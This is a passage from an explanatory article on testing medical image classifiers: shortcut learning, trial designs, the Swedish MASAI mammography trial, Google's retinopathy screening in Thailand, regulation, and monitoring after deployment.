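Suppose a hospital installs the marker-reader, which gives one score to images with the marker and another to images without it. If 10% of the hospital's patients have the disease, and the marker appears on the images of half the sick patients and half the healthy ones, recalibration on enough local cases will turn both scores into 10%. The classifier will then be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives every patient the same score. Changing the threshold on the original scores doesn't help either, because the hospital can only flag everyone, no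 one, or one of the two marker groups, which have the same rate of disease.

A weaker link between the marker and the disease is harder to notice. If the marker appears on 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, the recalibrated probabilities are about 21% with a marker and 4.5% without one. Both are correct on average, so a calibration check would show no error, even if the hospital checked marked and unmarked images separately. But a patient with obvious disease and no marker would still get 4.5%. The hospital can detect the problem by measuring sensitivity separately for patients with and without the marker, because any threshold between the two probabilities catches every sick patient with a marker and misses every sick patient without one.

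Kina and Petersen's correction for chest drains adjusted images with and without a drain separately, so it could change how patients were ranked. It helped because their networks had also learned something about the lung. The same correction would give every patient the same score if it were applied to the marker-reader, so the marker-reader's developers would have to train a new classifier.

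## Trials with patients, regulators' demands and monitoring after release

Even careful tests on a hospital's own stored images cannot show whether a classifier helps patients, because no doctor used its output to treat the people in those images. Whether it helps depends on which patients come to the hospital, how doctors respond to the output, and whether a different diagnosis changes the patient's care.

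### What doctors do with the output

The invented hospital's classifier flags 85 of 100 pneumonias. Suppose a doctor working alone would find 80, including 71 that the classifier flags and 9 that it misses. If the doctor uses the classifier, accepts every correct flag and sticks to every correct suspicion when there is no flag, the doctor finds 94. A doctor who simply follows the classifier finds 85. A doctor who dismisses half of the 14 flags on pneumonias they would have missed alone, and drops 6 of the 9 correct suspicions because the classifier didn't flag them, finds 81. The classifier's sensitivity is 85% in all three cases.

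*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the introduction in American clinics of computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms for the radiologist. One study found 34% more in situ cancers (cancers that have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue), but this increase could be due to chance. It found no increase in invasive cancers. The software also raised false positives and costs, and its use in screening could not be justified.

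A trial can also expose a classifier that relies on a shortcut if the shortcut only gives staff information they already suspect, because patients will do no better with the classifier than without it. The trial would not show why, though, and a classifier whose shortcut gave doctors new information could even benefit patients.

### Silent running, prospective studies and randomized trials

| Design | What the researchers do | What remains unknown |
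|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Run the classifier on patients as they arrive, without showing doctors the output | How doctors respond to it |
| Prospective accuracy study | Fix the plan, then enrol patients and compare the output with a reference standard | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
| Randomized trial | Let chance decide which patients' images doctors read with the classifier | Whether the result holds for other hospitals, versions and ways of using it |

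Silent running, in which the classifier reads patients' images but clinicians don't see its results, is the cheapest kind of trial and puts no patient at risk. It shows how many images the classifier rejects, how often the connection fails and how many patients the classifier would flag. If the researchers fix their plan beforehand and collect the patients' diagnoses, it is also a prospective accuracy study.

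Some studies fall between these designs. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish mammography study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the software's result. Any examination that scored above a preset limit then went to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither reader had flagged it. Every woman's images went through all the readings, so the researchers could compare several combinations of readers and software on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that software plus one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09). But because the software's result could not influence the two readers, the study provides little evidence of how radiologists read when a score is on the screen.

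### The Swedish mammography trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries struggle to find enough radiologists to do this. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden tested whether software could decide which examinations need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two reading procedures. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result.

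In the software group, reading went as follows:

1. The program, Transpara version 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above they first read the images plain, then with the program's marks on suspicious areas.
4. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests, except for obvious false alarms. Otherwise the decision was theirs.

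In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without the software, and the second knew the first one's verdict. The table combines results from Gommers and colleagues with counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With software | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
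| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, and the trial mainly tested whether screening with the software would miss more of them. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of at most 20%, or a ratio of 1.20. The rate of interval cancers with the software was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which is below that limit.

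The trial did not establish the 12% reduction (p = 0.41), and its data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless calls the reduction a clinically relevant improvement. The rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 women. The trial would have needed more than five times as many participants for the same ratio to be statistically significant.

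Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which emerged later. It was 338 of 420 with the software and 262 of 355 without it. The rise is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, yet 65 more were diagnosed in the software group, a difference that chance would seldom produce. Most likely, radiologists using the software found some cancers that would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years.

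Finding such a cancer early may save a woman's life or lead to treatment for something that would never have harmed her. Hernström and colleagues report 68 in situ cancers in the software group against 45 in the other, but it is somewhat reassuring that about half of the extra ones were high-grade and that the number of lowest-grade cancers did not increase. Later screening rounds will help to settle this, because cancers that doctors have already found should not appear in them. The trial did not measure deaths, but its leader, Kristina Lång, calls the interval cancer rate "a very good surrogate measure" of them in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*.

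Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with the software over the whole trial. The reduction was 44.3% in an interim analysis of 80,033 women, which could have stopped the trial if radiologists had been finding too few cancers. Lång and colleagues did not time the radiologists, but they estimate that the interim saving equals 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

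### What the Swedish result applies to

The trial supports using one version of one program, in one reading procedure, with one manufacturer's mammography machines. A shortcut tied to the scanner model, like the one Tsue and colleagues found, would therefore have had little chance to cause harm. Sixteen radiologists at a single centre read the mammograms, and 14 of them had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The researchers did not record participants' ethnicity.

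The Swedish trial does not show that the software could work alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal in which radiologists would read only the examinations that software rates as high-risk. On stored images, this cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The Swedish interim data give a similar figure. Radiologists found 6 of the software group's 244 cancers, or 2.5%, among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, whose examinations no radiologist would have read under such a scheme. The screening programme would have to decide whether the time saved justifies missing these cancers, since this can't be determined from the trial.

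Like the Swedish study, studies with different procedures found higher detection with software. In a Korean study where one radiologist reads each mammogram, software support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools this result with those of the two Swedish studies and gets a ratio of 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55), but advises readers not to use the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports detection of 6.7 per 1,000 with software and 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women, and a rise from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark. Neither study was randomized, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of these gains.

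### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested Google's classifier for diabetic retinopathy on stored retinal photographs from the national screening programme. The classifier's AUC was 0.987. It detected 97% of cases that needed referral, while the programme's graders detected 73%. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders.

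Two of the researchers' choices inflated these scores. They left out 4,595 of 29,943 photographs, about 15%, because the program, the local grader or both had judged them unreadable. They also had experts check mainly the cases on which the program and the grader disagreed. They estimated that if experts had checked every case, sensitivity would have fallen to 86% for the program and 61% for the graders.

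Clinics then began using the program, and Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of them for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections delayed the rest. One nurse said that in the first two hours they could screen only ten patients, who had been waiting since six in the morning.

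None of this would have lowered the AUC on the stored photographs, because it was calculated without the rejected ones. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that part of the team's remedy was to send unreadable images to eye specialists, who looked at them with the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

A prospective study, probably the one that this fieldwork accompanied, came out two years later. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine clinics, with a specialist checking every image for safety. The program's sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and both had a specificity of about 95%. So the program could still recognise the disease in working clinics, and the earlier problems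 had come from the conditions in which it was used. The study excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed, and 31.5% of patients were referred, for reasons that included unreadable images and poor eyesight.

The study had no comparison group of patients screened in the old way. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a published comment on the study, therefore treats some of the supposed advantages as open questions, such as whether patients are more likely to follow a referral when they hear the result immediately.

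### What regulators require

MIT Technology Review observed in 2020 that American and European rules dealt mainly with accuracy and did not require proof that patients do better. As of late 2026, neither set of rules generally requires a randomized trial before a classifier can be sold.

In the United States, most image classifiers reach the market through the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) route. The maker has to show, often with a test on stored images, that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of product need more evidence. The first eye-screening program that the agency authorized was tested in a prospective trial of 900 patients, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Since the end of 2022, American law has also let a maker agree on future changes with the agency in a "predetermined change control plan" and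 then make them without a new application.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation generally requires a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the maker's evidence. The maker must supply a clinical evaluation and keep collecting data after release. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for training data, record-keeping and human oversight, but these do not yet apply to medical devices.

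Authorization therefore gives a buyer limited assurance. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu, Daneshjou and colleagues examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the American agency had authorized by the end of 2020. The summaries reported only retrospective studies for 126 devices (97%) and no test at more than one site for 93 (72%). The same year, van Leeuwen and colleagues found that 64 of 100 radiology products on sale in Europe had no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy. These counts are old, and the American list has since passed a thousand devices, so today's shares may differ. A hospital considering a product can ask the seller for the study behind it, which is more useful than figures for the whole market.

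### What authors should report

Three guidelines set out what a published study should contain. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test prediction models, including classifiers, SPIRIT-AI covers the plans of clinical trials, and CONSORT-AI covers their results. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, go through several of the items:

- where the data came from, why the researchers chose them, and whether they represent the intended patients
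- the minimum quality an image must have, and whether the manufacturer's software has already processed it
- who is meant to use the program, with what training, and how they should use its display
- which hardware and software it needs
- whether it goes on learning after release

If the Thai clinics had compared the second item with their own lighting, they might have expected photographs to be rejected. But these rules only cover reporting. A paper that states that its sick and healthy patients came from different archives can still satisfy the guideline, and the reader has to recognize why that matters.

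### Monitoring when diagnoses arrive late

After installing the classifier, a hospital should log the software version, the scanner and its settings, the score and threshold, and any rejected image. It should also record the doctor's decision and, once known, the final diagnosis with its date and source. Without the version and the scanner, nobody can later trace a change in performance to its cause.

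Scores are available at once, so the hospital can monitor how many patients the classifier flags. The invented hospital's classifier flags about 175 in every 1,000 patients, and chance alone would rarely take that count below 139 or above 211. If darker images lowered every score by one standard deviation, as in the earlier example, the count would fall to 61 and the hospital would notice within days. But a change in the count does not prove a fault. If a winter epidemic doubled the prevalence of pneumonia, a classifier that worked as before would flag 250.

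The Swedish trial had such a shift. The software's maker had set the scale so that each score would go to about 10% of examinations, but only 7.2% of the women with a score got a 10. They may simply have been healthier than the women used to set the scale. Even so, a screening programme that had planned its second readings around 10% would have had about a quarter fewer than expected.

The number of flagged X-rays can also stay steady when the classifier fails completely. Suppose it responds only to the stamp on bedside X-rays, and staff begin to stamp the same number of X-rays regardless of how sick the patients are. It will still flag 175 in 1,000, but it will catch only 17 or 18 of the 100 pneumonias. The hospital needs to compare the flags with patients' diagnoses to notice this.

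Diagnoses of flagged patients usually come first, because doctors follow up the flags. These diagnoses are enough to calculate the positive predictive value but not to count missed cases. Someone has to examine patients whom the classifier did not flag to find those. Retinal Physician describes an English evaluation of eye-screening software in which people assessed every positive case and a random 10% of the negative ones. At the invented hospital, 10,000 patients would produce 8,250 unflagged X-rays, 150 of them with pneumonia. An expert who reread a random tenth would find about 15 of these cases. Multiplying by ten gives an estimated 150 missed cases. Since the classifier caught 850, its estimated sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 92%. This estimate would still leave out any pneumonia that the expert could not see.

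Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) checked Google's eye program after its release, using about 1% of the photographs from one hospital (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*). A share this small is enough where there are many patients.

Some missed cases surface only after years, and until then sensitivity looks too high. If only a third of the 82 interval cancers in the Swedish software group had appeared by the time sensitivity was calculated, the result would have been about 93% instead of 80.5%. A hospital that compared this year's patients with those of two years ago would wrongly think its classifier had improved. It should compare groups of patients after the same length of follow-up, and rely on score counts and rereading in the meantime.

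### When an update needs new testing

An update can change a classifier's results more than a new scanner does. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* uses stored mammograms to compare two versions of the program from the Swedish trial. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%, so the newer version was no better at picking them out.

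In the Swedish procedure, mammograms with the top score get a second reader, so this update would change which mammograms are read twice. Lång and colleagues are keeping the trial's mammograms to run new versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This can quickly catch a version that has become worse, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

How much testing an update needs depends on what it changes.

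| Change | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| A repair that should leave scores alone | Rerun stored images and confirm that the scores are the same |
| A new threshold or recalibration | Measure sensitivity and specificity on recent local cases |
| A retrained network | Repeat the shortcut and subgroup tests, then run it silently on new patients |
| A new role, such as reading without a radiologist | A new prospective study, and a randomized trial if mistakes could do serious harm |

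Comparing average scores is not enough for a retrained network, given how differently D'Amour and colleagues' nearly equal copies behaved.

### Should regulators test AI as they test drugs?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared classifiers to drugs, a parallel that Ratti and Zuchowski set out in detail. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that patients who take them do better. Classifiers are similar in that they depend on statistical associations, owe little to medical theory and are hard to interpret. On this view, trials should be good enough for classifiers if they are good enough for drugs.

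Ratti and Zuchowski think this conclusion does not follow. Trials work for drugs in spite of those three features, so sharing them does not guarantee that trials will work for software. The lesson they take from medicine is that testing a drug shows researchers not only whether it works, but also the right dose, timing and kind of patient, and the limits beyond which it stops helping. They want developers to gather the same kind of information about a classifier: the conditions in which it works, how well it performs there, and what it is for. A hospital could then check whether its own conditions fall within those limits.

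This fits the evidence from Thailand, where room lighting and internet speed affected how useful the program was. It also suits a product that changes, unlike a drug, whose molecule is the same everywhere and will be the same in five years. The Swedish trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, and a newer version of the program already exists. If every retrained version needed a trial of that size, hospitals would always be using either outdated or untested software.

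The parallel is stronger on whether patients do better, which is the question trials were designed to answer. Lång and colleagues could not have learned from a list of conditions, however complete, whether radiologists would grow careless when they saw a low score. They expected the scores to influence the radiologists and designed the procedure to use that influence, but they needed a comparison group to find out that false positives did not rise. They also warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the software as they get used to it, which a trial may be too short to show.

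Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, objects to relying on test results alone, however the tests are designed. Grote argues that when people can't understand how a classifier reaches its results, it is hard to know whether it will work elsewhere and hard for doctors to work with it well, and so prefers models that people can understand from the start. A good trial can show whether the doctors who took part work well with the classifier. It provides much less evidence that the classifier will work elsewhere, because a trial at one centre can succeed with a classifier that depends on something peculiar to that centre.

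It would be sensible to use randomized trials to test a new way of working, such as replacing one of two readers with a classifier, and faster tests for each later version of the classifier used in the same way. The faster tests would have to include the searches for shortcuts, since the original trial could not have revealed shortcuts learned by a later version. Regulators would then need to decide how much a version can differ from the one in the trial before the trial stops counting as evidence for it, and there is no agreed measure of that difference.
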